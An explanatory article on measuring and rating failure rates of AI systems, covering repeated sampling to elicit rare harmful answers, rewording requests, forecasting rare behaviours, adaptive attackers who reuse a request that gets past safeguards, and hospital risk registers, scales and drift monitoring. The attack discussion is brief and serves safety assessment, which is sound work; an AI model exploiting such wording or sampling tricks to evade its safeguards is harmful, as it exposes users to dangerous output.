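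Sending a model the same request many times helps find rare failures on that request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

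Some of those may be mistakes by the automated judge, which Angell and colleagues acknowledge is fallible. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if the model never failed.

### Votes between several models

Engineers often reduce failures by running three copies of a component and taking the majority answer. If three models each fail on 5% of demands, independently, the majority vote fails on about 0.7%. But if half of each model's failures have a cause that makes all three fail at once, the vote fails on about 2.7% of demands, nearly four times as many.

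Tunctürk and colleagues tested such a vote on a program that reads a chemical's official web page and lists its hazard warnings. They ran three models ten times on each of nine substances:

| System | Failed runs | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote, predicted from the single models | | 3.6% to 6.2% |
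| Majority vote, as observed | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote was much better than the weakest model but not clearly better than the best one. Two weak models can outvote a strong one that is right. A company considering a vote should therefore compare it with its best single model, not with the average.

These results do not show that shared errors cancel the benefit of the vote. No two models failed on the same run, so the researchers had to assume a share of common failures to estimate their effect. Raising that share from zero to the maximum moved the top of the predicted range only from 6.2% to 7.2%, because a shared failure requires the best model to fail too, and it hardly ever did. Shared errors would matter more among three equally good models, and models from different families have given identical wrong answers in other tests.

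The step that combines the answers was a bigger concern. If it failed on 5% of demands, the predicted failure rate for the whole system would be 8.3% to 10.8%, hardly better than the middle model alone. The one failed vote happened after a server error removed one model's answer. The other two then had to agree, and one of them had left out a warning.

With only nine substances, even the ranking is uncertain. The ranges in the table show the effect of different priors but not sampling error. By the 3 / n rule, GPT-5-mini's 90 runs without a failure give an upper limit of 3.3% if the runs are independent. If repeat runs on the same substance add no information, there are only nine tests, and the exact upper limit is 28%. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once, the ranges for the vote and the best model overlapped.

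### Failures too rare for ordinary tests

A chatbot that answers a million requests a day and fails on one in a million will fail about once a day. Ordinary testing would require three million tests without a failure to support a rate that low, so researchers have tried two shortcuts.

#### Making failures more common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling estimates a model's failure rate by sampling from a modified version that fails more often. For each failure, the tester calculates how many times more likely the modified version was to give that answer than the original, and divides the failure's count of 1 by that ratio. Suppose the modified version gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time. In 500 samples, about 50 are harmful, and each counts as a thousandth of a failure. Together they count as 0.05 failures, so the estimated failure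 rate is 0.05 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimated rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their method needs access to the model's parameters, so a customer who can only send questions can't use it.

The method's lowest estimates are hard to check. It was compared with 10,000 ordinary samples per request, but 10,000 samples without a failure rule out only failure rates above 3 in 10,000, and some of the estimates are millions of times lower than that.

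The estimated rate of harmful answers also depended heavily on how a request was worded. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate was about one in eight million, but for the worst of 25 rewordings with much the same meaning, it was 28%. A very low rate for a single wording is therefore weak evidence that harmful answers will be rare if users will ask the same thing in many ways.

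Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated failure rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion on very small models. Some methods often found no failures and so estimated the rate as zero. Another avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The best method depended on whether the researchers penalised underestimates more heavily than overestimates, so an assessor who worries mainly about catastrophes might prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

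#### Extrapolating from the worst results

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from requests on which the model came closest to failing. They proceed as follows:

1. Estimate, for every request in a test, the probability that the model gives a harmful answer.
2. Take the ten requests with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit a straight line that relates these probabilities, on a transformed scale, to how rare such requests are.
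4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in use.

In this extrapolation, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the logarithm of the highest failure probability by the same factor. If one request in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³, the exponent has shrunk in size by a quarter, from −4 to −3. If it shrinks by a quarter again, to −2.25, the worst of 10,000 requests should have a failure probability of about 0.6%. The worst of 100,000 should reach about 2%.

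Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 900 requests to forecast how likely the model was to fail on the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, but an ordinary test of 900 requests might have shown no failures.

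The method assumes that requests in use come from the same source as those in the test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real users' messages with a toxicity label, taken from a collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

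Their explanation is that the test may lack a rare kind of request. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to fail, a test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompts, while ten billion prompts in use will contain about a hundred. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts. Jones and colleagues' forecasts may have done better because their test requests were probably more alike than real users' messages, since they had generated the requests for each substance from a single instruction to another model.

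Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. The method could help a developer, but not a hospital that has to assess a finished product.

### Failures that an attacker looks for

All these methods assume that demands arrive with some frequency, even if nobody knows exactly what it is. Jones and colleagues, for example, limit their forecasts to people who do not adapt to the model's answers, but a real attacker chooses the next request based on how the model responds.

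When people attack a model, past frequencies are a poor guide to the next month, because the share of use made up by a given request is not stable enough to put into the formula. Suppose just one request gets past a chatbot's safeguards, and ordinary users send it about once a day. An attacker who finds it can send it a thousand times in the next hour and post it online for others to use. Nearly all the attackers' requests then succeed, although the model has not changed. Once the developer blocks the request, the failure rate drops until somebody finds another.

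An assessor can instead measure how often attackers with a stated amount of skill, time and access succeed. Even this takes many attempts. If three expert teams each spend a week on the chatbot and all fail, the 95% upper limit on the share of such teams that would succeed is still 63%. The result also doesn't cover a team with a new technique or predict how many teams will try. A risk assessment should therefore list attacks separately, with the effort each would take, instead of adding them to a failure rate from ordinary use, such as the X-ray model's 6.8%.

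## Turning the evidence into a likelihood rating

The hospital keeps a risk register, a list with one row for each thing that could go wrong. In the row for the X-ray model, the assessor has to rate likelihood with a word such as "unlikely" or "likely". The hospital has measured a miss rate of 6.8%, which rises to 9.4% if the model does as badly on children as is consistent with the five test images. Before choosing a word, the assessor has to decide what period the rating covers and estimate how often a miss harms anyone.

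### From a rate per use to a number per year

With about 2,000 collapsed lungs a year, the hospital should expect the model to miss about 136, or 188 at the higher rate. If the register covers a year, "the model misses a collapsed lung" is certain to happen, so the expected number of misses is more useful than any word for likelihood.

A failure that is very unlikely in any single use can be almost certain over a year. If the probability of failure is 1 in 10,000 per use and the system has 100,000 independent uses a year, the expected number of failures is ten, and the chance of a year without any is about 1 in 22,000. If failures cluster, for example after a bad update, a year without failures is more likely, but the long-run average is still ten a year.

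Companies also set their limits in different units. MEDTEQ's *ISO 14971*, a blog post by a medical device specialist, reports that some manufacturers accept a severe event less than once in a million years of use, while others accept one in 100,000 uses. If each device is used 100 times a year, the second limit allows one event in 1,000 years of use, a thousand times as many as the first.

### From a missed lung to a harmed patient

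To get from misses to harm, the hospital needs to know how often the radiologists' own check of the image fails, and how often the patient then comes to serious harm. Suppose the check fails for 10% of misses, because the image waits too long or the radiologist overlooks the collapse as well, and the delay seriously harms 5% of those patients. (Both figures are invented, like the rest of the example.)

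136 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.68 serious harms a year

That is about one every 18 months, with a 49% chance of at least one in a given year. With 188 misses, the expected number is 0.94 a year and the chance is 61%.

Each percentage must describe only the cases left over from the previous step. A radiologist who overlooks few collapsed lungs in general may overlook a much larger share of those the model missed, because faint or cluttered images are hard for both. If the radiologist's check fails for 20% of the model's misses instead of 10%, the expected harm doubles to 1.36 a year, even though the model hasn't changed. To measure this failure rate, the hospital could ask a second radiologist to reread a sample of unflagged images, and record how long each image had waited.

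The rating also depends on who keeps the register. A manufacturer that sells the model to 50 similar hospitals should expect about 34 serious harms a year, so it would have to rate such harm "almost certain", even though each hospital would expect fewer than one a year.

The hospital can also set targets by working backwards from the harm it will accept, as Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, recommends. Suppose it will accept one serious harm in ten years. If the radiologists' review stays the same, the model can miss only 20 collapsed lungs a year, a miss rate of 1%. If the model stays the same, the review can fail to catch only about 1.5% of the model's misses. The hospital could not have learned from a rating of "likely" that both targets are far from the current figures.

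### Assuming that the software will fail

IEC 62304 is the international standard for developing medical software. According to Johner Institute, its 2006 edition required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability of malfunction wherever a malfunction could lead to a hazard, because experts did not agree on how to estimate the true probability with traditional statistics. For years, manufacturers therefore had a reason not to estimate the failure rate.

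An amendment, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), brought in a risk-based way of sorting software into three safety classes:

- **Class A:** the software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or the risk is acceptable once measures outside the software are taken into account.
- **Class B:** the risk is still unacceptable after those measures, but the worst possible harm is a non-serious injury.
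- **Class C:** the risk is still unacceptable, and the possible harm is death or serious injury.

The class determines how much of the standard applies. Only class C requires a detailed design for every software unit, but the amendment extended system testing to all three classes. The outside measures can be hardware, separate software or health care procedures, such as a radiologist's review. The X-ray tool would be class C unless that review made the risk acceptable, in which case it would be class A.

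The amendment kept the assumption of certain failure but narrowed its use. Johner Institute quotes the amended text as "Probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1", and explains that this applies only when choosing the class. Georg Heidenreich, who followed the discussions in the standard's working group, says the 100% was meant for classification, not for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Manufacturers can therefore use realistic probabilities in the risk assessment.

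Some guidance gives likelihood even less weight. BSI's *Medical device software*, a guide to applying the ISO 14971 risk standard to software, advises evaluating most risks from software faults on severity alone, because software doesn't wear out and the probability of a fault is very hard to estimate.

The objection is that the rating then depends almost entirely on severity. If we assume the X-ray model misses every collapsed lung, the calculation above gives ten serious harms a year instead of 0.68. A model that misses half of all cases would get the same result as one that misses 2%, so improving the model would not improve its rating. This is defensible for choosing a class, because the manufacturer has to decide how carefully to develop the software before there is anything to test. But on a risk register, it hides the difference in miss rates that the hospital paid to measure. Johner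 Institute adds that use errors are also hard to estimate, yet nobody asks manufacturers to assume that users always make them.

Johner Institute's own substitute does not work for learned models. The institute suggests that manufacturers can assume a failure probability of at most 1% per use if they follow good practice and their tests run close to 100% of the relevant code. The X-ray model's estimated miss rate is nearly seven times that. A neural network runs almost all of its code on every image, so a single test would achieve nearly full code coverage but show almost nothing about how the model performs on other images.

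### Words and levels

If the hospital does use words, it needs to define them. The blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (eight2late, 2009) cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po in which people understood verbal descriptions of probability very differently, even with guidelines in front of them. It also cites an analysis by Douglas Hubbard in which 75% of answers on five-point scales were a 3 or a 4, which means the scales had little more than two levels in practice.

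The invented hospital writes a range beside each word, for the chance that the event happens at least once in a year:

| Rating | Chance within a year |
|---|---|
| Rare | Below 1% |
| Unlikely | 1% to 10% |
| Possible | 10% to 50% |
| Likely | 50% to 90% |
| Almost certain | Above 90% |

Serious harm from a missed lung is rated "possible" at 49% and "likely" at 61%. Both figures come from the same model and tests, and differ only in how pessimistic the assessor is about children. The hospital should therefore decide in advance which end of a range to rate. A cautious buyer of an opaque model would use the upper end, which gives a rating of "likely".

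*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much longer scale for general-purpose AI. Probabilistic risk assessment is a method from nuclear power and aerospace that breaks an accident into steps and estimates a probability for each. The paper's version has nine likelihood levels. The top one, LL-8, runs from 1 in 10 up to certainty, and each level below it is ten times less likely, down to LL-1, which has a lower limit of 1 in 100 million. LL-0 is for events less likely than 1 in a trillion. The scale has no level for probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, such as the 1 in a billion that aviation regulators have traditionally required per flight hour.

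Assessors fix a time frame before they start, such as one year or five, and this choice strongly affects the rating. The chance of serious harm from the X-ray model is 49% within a year, which is LL-8, but about 1 in 3,000 per collapsed lung, which is LL-5. Assessors then look up the likelihood and severity in the framework's table of risk levels, which run from 0 to 9. In the lowest severity category, which starts at one death, LL-8 gives a risk level of 4 and LL-5 gives 2.

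Assessors estimate the likelihood of a whole scenario by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. In a simplified example, Wisakanto and colleagues multiply the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Test results can inform the estimate for a single step. If attackers got past a safety filter in 30% of trials, the assessor would consider how closely the trials resembled real conditions, then treat the result as partial evidence of how likely someone is to evade the safeguards.

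It is better to multiply the estimates before choosing the level. If an assessor knows only that each of three steps is in the top band, between 10% and 100%, the product could be anything from 0.1% to 100%, which covers three levels.

The scale comes with reference examples to help people judge small probabilities, and several are in the wrong range. The chance of throwing a double six three times in a row is about 1 in 47,000, but the table puts it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The table also lists being dealt a straight flush in poker as more likely than four of a kind, when it is much less likely. The framework's workbook is an early version, so its makers can easily correct these errors. But an assessor's sense of whether a language model has a 1-in-50,000 chance of failing deserves little trust if people who design such scales misjudge dice and cards, where anyone can calculate the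 odds.

### Scoring failure modes

Hospitals and factories often use failure mode and effects analysis. A team lists the ways a process could fail and scores each from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and detectability, with a higher detectability score for failures that are harder to notice. The team then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. For the X-ray model, the radiologist's review would affect the detectability score.

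Multiplying the scores treats them as quantities, although they only give an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, show how this can distort priorities. A failure with a severity of 3 and other scores of 8 and 8 has the same priority number, 192, as one with a severity of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8. If the team raises both severities by one point, the first number rises to 256 and the second only to 216, so the failure with the milder consequences now looks more urgent. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible priority numbers, and some can come from 24 different combinations of scores.

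Shebl and colleagues also compared the scores with incident reports. Two hospital teams analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. They expected most of the failures they listed to happen at least once a month, whereas the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected a repeat about once a year. One failure that a team expected every three or four days was recorded as "rare" in the incident database. The teams may still have been right, because staff report only some incidents and the comparison rested on 13 reports. More worryingly, neither team thought of omitted doses, the failure that staff had reported most often, and no scoring method can correct for a failure that is missing from the list.

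Individual scorers differ widely too. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, staff at two institutions scored the possible failures of a radiotherapy technique. The scorers' highest priority numbers ranged from 90 to 420. Some scorers used the whole scale from 1 to 10, and others used as little of it as 1 to 4. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, another radiotherapy study, further examined only failures that scored at least 100. That cut-off would have excluded every failure rated by the scorer whose maximum was 90.

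Discussion narrows these differences but doesn't always remove them. The specialists in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* agreed on what each failure meant but not on all the scores, and detectability was the hardest to agree on. This is a bad sign for the X-ray model, because detectability represents the step the hospital knows least about. In the surface-guided study, two physicists scored separately and then settled on joint scores with the team. They didn't record how far apart they had been, so a reader of the final list can't tell whether a score of 5 was unanimous or a compromise between 2 and 8.

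Counting can replace some of this opinion. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* estimates probability and detectability from a clinic's own quality-control data. The hospital could do something similar, since it has a tested miss rate and can time its radiologists. It might as well then report the percentages and omit the scores.

### Points for observable facts

Another way to reduce opinion is to ask only about things that people can check. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, list 64 factors that affect likelihood or impact. Instead of asking how probable a biased decision is, the assessor asks whether anyone has tested for bias, whether the application is new, and how often such incidents have happened before. As a rule of thumb, a risk starts at 1 on a five-point scale and gains a point for each relevant factor. The score is then:

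risk = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

The main advantage is that a colleague can audit the answers. If someone writes on the form that the developer tested the model on children, there should be a test report. Murphy and Matthews also hope that specific questions will make it harder for a team in a hurry to approve a project as "low risk" without proper scrutiny. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the framework in practice.

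However, the points do not measure a failure rate. Model complexity is a likelihood factor for model risks, and interpretability is one for risks of perception and understanding, so a complex, opaque network could gain a point in both categories even if it had passed 30,000 tests. Control effectiveness is also rated from 1 to 5, and the formula gives odd results at both ends of that scale. The lowest rating still reduces the risk by 20%, and the highest reduces it to zero. A hospital that rated its radiologists 5 as a control would therefore record no risk, regardless of how often the model failed.

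One gap in the data can also raise several ratings. The developer's test set includes only five children. An assessor could enter this as poor source data, which adds a point to a data risk, and again as a diverse patient population, which adds a point to an ethical risk. The rule of thumb counts only factors from a risk's own category, so neither risk gains two points, but one fact has still raised two ratings in the register. Murphy and Matthews deal mainly with a different overlap, between likelihood and impact. They separate system autonomy, which affects impact, from model complexity, which affects likelihood, and argue that the small remaining overlaps hardly matter when scores are added. But four points are enough to move a rating from the bottom of this scale to the top, so even one repeated point matters. The hospital can write the underlying fact beside each point so that readers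 can see when two ratings depend on the same one.

### Starting from certainty and working down

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces BenchRisk, a method for rating benchmarks, not the models that people test with them. BenchRisk lists 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users and gives each the maximum likelihood, 1.0. It lowers that likelihood only on evidence that the benchmark's makers have adopted one of 196 listed safeguards.

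One of the failures is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like and tune their models to it. It has a severity of 0.8 and an initial likelihood of 1.0, so the initial risk is 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8. Restricting access reduces the likelihood by 70%, which lowers the risk to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, gets credit for such a restriction, but the risk for WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, stays at 0.8 because it gets no credit.

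A hospital could borrow the principle for failures that it has no numbers for, and rate each one as certain until the developer produces a document that justifies a lower rating. Developers would then no longer benefit from providing no evidence. Unlike the assumption in IEC 62304, this approach would also reward them for improving the model.

Experts still have to judge the size of each reduction, and multiplying the reductions assumes that the safeguards work independently. Two independent safeguards that each cut the likelihood by 70% bring it down to 9% of its original value, but if both stop the same failures, they bring it down only to 30%. The resulting 0.09 or 0.3 is also not an observed frequency, so the hospital should not multiply it by 2,000 cases and report the result as expected misses.

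### When assessors disagree

Five of BenchRisk's creators separately scored the same benchmark to test how consistent the method was. All five agreed on 117 of the 196 safeguards (60%). Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.53, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The scorers knew the method well and were judging whether the benchmark had adopted each safeguard, which should be easier than estimating a probability. McGregor and colleagues traced most of the disagreements to scorers' slips or to questions that called for subjective judgement.

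Estimating the risks of advanced AI is harder because experts often have no past events to count. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* concludes that expert elicitation, the structured collection of expert judgements, may be necessary for rare and severe risks, but that its proper use and limits are still underexplored in this field. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that their framework's results may not be perfectly reproducible. Reviewers of the framework asked for exercises in which assessors could practise and check their calibration before a real assessment.

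In their framework, each team member makes an estimate alone. If the estimates differ widely, the members compare their reasons, may revise their estimates, and then record the highest one that remains. This guards against a confident majority downplaying a real danger. But a team of ten will tend to record a higher risk than a team of three, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high estimate. This makes it hard to compare systems rated by teams of different sizes.

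The choice of rule can change the X-ray model's rating. Suppose three radiologists guess how often the review fails after a miss, and answer 2%, 10% and 30%.

| Rule | Review fails | Serious harms a year | Chance of at least one | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 0.68 | 49% | Possible |
| Average | 14% | 0.95 | 61% | Likely |
| Highest | 30% | 2.04 | 87% | Likely |

The hospital should keep all three answers on file whichever rule it uses, because a register that shows only "likely" would hide the fifteenfold spread between them. That spread is a reason for the hospital to check its own records, which could settle the question.

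### How a matrix can reverse the order of risks

Many organisations combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a coloured grid with one on each axis. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises these matrices but notes that their supporters recommend them especially when there is little data. Cox's mathematical analysis in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

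For example, suppose the hospital's matrix has a "moderate" band for losses between $100,000 and $1 million, and rates a "possible" moderate loss as medium and a "likely" one as high.

| Risk | Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | $900,000 | $441,000 | Medium |
| B | 51% | $110,000 | $56,100 | High |

The matrix ranks B above A, although A's expected loss is nearly eight times as large. Expected losses can differ even more within one cell. A third risk with an 11% chance of losing $110,000 would have an expected loss of about $12,000 but the same medium rating as A.

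Cox showed that a risk matrix can do worse than random choice when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Many AI systems have this pattern of risks. For example, the X-ray model's false alarms probably outnumber its misses, and each false alarm takes up a minute or two of a radiologist's time.

More levels would reduce the errors but not remove them, since any boundary separates two nearly equal numbers. The simplest remedy is to write the estimate and its range in the cell next to the colour, and to rank risks by the numbers where there are any. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows this. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, it accepts formats including a verbal score, a matrix and a probability distribution. The paper warns that numbers can also mislead if they reduce wide uncertainty to one precise-looking figure.

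### When there is no estimate

When a form doesn't allow blanks, people who don't know the likelihood often choose "medium", which feels neutral. But this places the risk above those rated low and below those rated high, when nobody knows whether it belongs there. It also makes further investigation unlikely, because a medium risk rarely gets money for new tests.

The tests on children are close to this situation. The range for the model's miss rate is 0.5% to 72%, so among 100 cases a year it could miss anywhere from one every two years to 72 every year. A middle rating would fit neither extreme. The hospital could instead record the likelihood as "not established" in the register, along with the range and the test that would narrow it. It should also record what it will do in the meantime, which might be to have a radiologist read every child's X-ray right away, whether or not the model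 flags it.

Rating every unknown as "almost certain" would be safer for each individual risk, but with enough unknowns, the hospital would have too many risks at the top of its register to see which to address first. This approach works better if the hospital then investigates the unknowns in order of severity.

### The finished X-ray record

The hospital can now complete the entry with the developer's miss rate of 20% for intensive care. Using the 22.5% miss rate from the 80 extra images the hospital collected would raise the expected total only from 136 misses to about 144.

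| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | The model does not flag a collapsed lung |
| Unit | Misses a year, among about 2,000 X-rays with a collapsed lung |
| Evidence | 35 misses in the developer's 1,000 tests, weighted to this hospital's patients: 6.8%, or about 136 a year |
| Coverage gap | Only five children tested; no tests on this hospital's fixed scanner |
| Opacity finding | In intensive care, the model missed 14 of 40 images with monitoring wires and 4 of 40 without; the cause of other misses is unknown |
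| Range | About 80 to 200 misses a year from sampling error; 188 if it misses 72% of collapsed lungs in children; a different fixed scanner could add more |
| Rating | A miss: almost certain. Serious harm within a year: likely (61%, at 188 misses), if review fails for 10% of misses and 5% of those patients come to serious harm |
| What would change it | Tests on 100 more children; labelled images from the fixed scanner; an audit of the radiologists' review; more patients with wires; a new model version, a new scanner or fewer night staff |

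The audit of the review should probably come first. With 136 misses a year, the radiologists' guesses of 2% to 30% put the chance of serious harm between 13% and 87%, while the two assumptions about children put it at 49% and 61%, a much narrower range. The audit also doesn't require access to the model, only the times when hospital staff opened the images and a second reading of those images.

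## Revising the estimate after release

The hospital's register entry ends with a list of what would change the estimate, starting with tests on children. During the first five months or so of use, a radiologist read every child's X-ray right away, whether or not the model flagged it, and confirmed 40 collapsed lungs. The model missed four of them. (These figures are invented too.) It also missed one of the five children's cases in the developer's test, which brings the total to 5 misses in 45 cases.

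| | Before release | After five months |
|---|---|---|
| Children: missed / cases | 1 / 5 | 5 / 45 |
| Children: miss rate | 20% | 11% |
| Children: two-sided 95% range | 0.5% to 72% | 3.7% to 24% |
| All patients: miss rate | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| All patients, with children at the top of their range | 9.4% | 7.0% |

The overall estimate falls slightly, from 136 expected misses a year to 127, because children are only 5% of cases. The range for children narrows from about 71 percentage points to 20, and the pessimistic total falls from 188 misses to 140. At 188 misses, the chance of at least one serious harm in a year was 61%. At 140 it is just over 50%, so the rating is still "likely", but two fewer misses would make it "possible".

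Intensive care now accounts for nearly two-thirds of the remaining sampling uncertainty. Testing another 60 children would reduce the uncertainty only slightly, so the next tests should be in intensive care.

Pooling the two sets of cases assumes that the model has the same miss rate on both. For this to be true, the hospital must be using the version that the developer tested, both must define a miss in the same way, and the children and their X-rays must be similar. Five test cases are far too few to check this assumption, but the hospital can see how much it affects the estimate by using only its own 40 cases. Those give a miss rate of 10% and a range of 2.8% to 24%, so here the assumption makes almost no difference. It would matter a great deal if the developer had tested the model on 500 children and it had missed 2%, because the pooled rate would then be 2.6%, far below the 10% in the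 hospital's own cases.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The hospital can count only the collapsed lungs that somebody found. If the radiologist overlooked half of those that the model missed, the model really missed eight of 44, or 18%. Images that are hard for the model tend to be hard for radiologists too, so this bias usually makes a model look better than it is.

A German study of a chatbot shows how far a count of flagged failures can fall short of the total. In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,035 conversations from the chatbot's first 129 days. Software sorted the conversations by quality, and experts who reviewed 45 flagged ones confirmed five critical events. In one of these, a user expressed suicidal thoughts and the chatbot did not give its emergency response. Clinicians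 then read a random 100 of the 1,803 conversations that the software had rated "good" and found four more critical events. If that 4% holds for all 1,803, they contain about 72 critical events, with a plausible range of roughly 30 to 180. An operator who had counted only the flagged conversations would have reported five. Lange and colleagues caution that the 4% is not an overall rate of critical events.

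Other outcomes take time. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Staff knew within one to three days whether a patient had needed intensive care, but a confirmed outpatient diagnosis took two to eight weeks. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), delays only make the estimate lag, as long as neither the delay nor which outcomes arrive depends on the model or the outcome. A bank finds out months later which borrowers defaulted, but it never finds out whether the applicants its model rejected would have repaid. To learn that, it would have to approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, and accept some losses.

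### A separate estimate for each situation

The hospital updated its figure for children and left the other strata alone. CUBICS does the same thing continuously for parts of a self-driving car. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operating environment into situations, such as rainy, windy nights, and count successes and failures in each. The evidence can come from shadow mode, in which the model runs in a real car but has no control over it. With the standard settings, the calculation for one situation is:

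estimated failure rate = (failures + 1) / (cases + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (cases + 2)

The extra numbers act as one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a situation with no data starts at 50%, with an uncertainty of 1. For the children in the X-ray example, the estimate would fall from 29% to 13%, and the uncertainty from 0.29 to 0.04. If a failure occurs when the car's sensors give an 80% chance of rain, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the rainy situation and 0.2 to the dry one. It then weights each situation's estimate by how often that situation occurs to get an overall figure.

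Herd and colleagues first tried this in a simulation of 5,000 operating cycles. They combined rain, wind and time of day into eight situations and gave each a fixed failure rate. CUBICS then estimated these rates from the outcomes. Its estimates converged towards the true rates, and the ranges stayed wider for rare situations.

The simulation confirms that the arithmetic works when its assumptions hold. Every situation had a constant failure rate, CUBICS received the correct situation as input, and every outcome was recorded correctly. On a real road, the failure rate may vary within a situation, for example by being higher for pedestrians in dark clothes. Sensors may also confuse fog with drizzle, and a missed pedestrian may go unnoticed if they were never in danger.

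They also tested an object detector on labelled photographs of real roads. It found 65% of the people both overall and in clear daylight, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The overall rate alone would not have shown this drop. However, the 22 people may come from only a few photographs, in which case they aren't independent tests.

CUBICS also gives old and new evidence the same weight. Suppose a model fails on 2% of its first 2,000 cases, then something changes and it fails on 6% of the next 200. The combined estimate would be only 2.4%. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest discounting old evidence in future versions. They also note that each added condition multiplies the number of situations, leaving many with almost no data.

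### Estimates for the current conditions

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes how to calculate a confidence score while a system is running. Such a score can help determine whether a car should slow down now, which an average over a year cannot. The paper's example is a self-parking car, and the hazard is hitting a pedestrian. Engineers start from that hazard and work backwards through a fault tree to conditions that could contribute to it, such as fog, poor lighting or high speed. They turn the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each condition changes the probability of the next event. As the car drives, the network receives the current weather, road type and speed, and updates the score.

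Experts set the network's initial probabilities, which simulated drives can then refine. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method only in a driving simulator and did not compare its scores with how often the detector failed. Some of the limits their software learned also look odd. Under one rule, a car travelling at high speed in heavy rain is within its safe conditions only when visibility is below about 2.6 km. (This assumes that the fog values are visibility in metres, as in the paper's list of conditions.) A score like this is better evidence of which conditions engineers considered than of the chance of failure.

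The hospital could build a simple version from its own counts. The model missed far more collapsed lungs in intensive care images with monitoring wires, so staff could send every such image straight to a radiologist.

### Drift alarms

Outcomes arrive late, so many organisations also monitor the model's inputs. Software compares each day's inputs with a reference set, often using the population stability index, and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a set limit.

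Small batches set these alarms off by chance. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring, drawing each day's data from the reference set, so every alarm was false. With 50 cases a day, the stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 100 cases it did so on 29 days, with 200 on an average of 1.6, and with 300 on none. The index sorted values into ten bins, so a batch of 50 put only about five cases in each, and a few more or fewer changed the index a lot. The hospital sees fewer than 40 collapsed lungs a week, so a weekly check of this kind would be almost useless.

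Another detector in the study had very few false alarms but missed nearly all the real changes that Singh introduced. Checking more inputs makes false alarms more common. If software checks 14 independent inputs a day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will raise at least one false alarm on about half of all days. Singh reports that stricter limits reduced false alarms but caused more real changes to be missed. However, the detailed results list the same number of false alarms with and without the stricter limits, so it's unclear how much they helped.

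Even a correct alarm doesn't mean that the model is failing more often. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) therefore bases its alarm on how much predictive models disagree about the new data.

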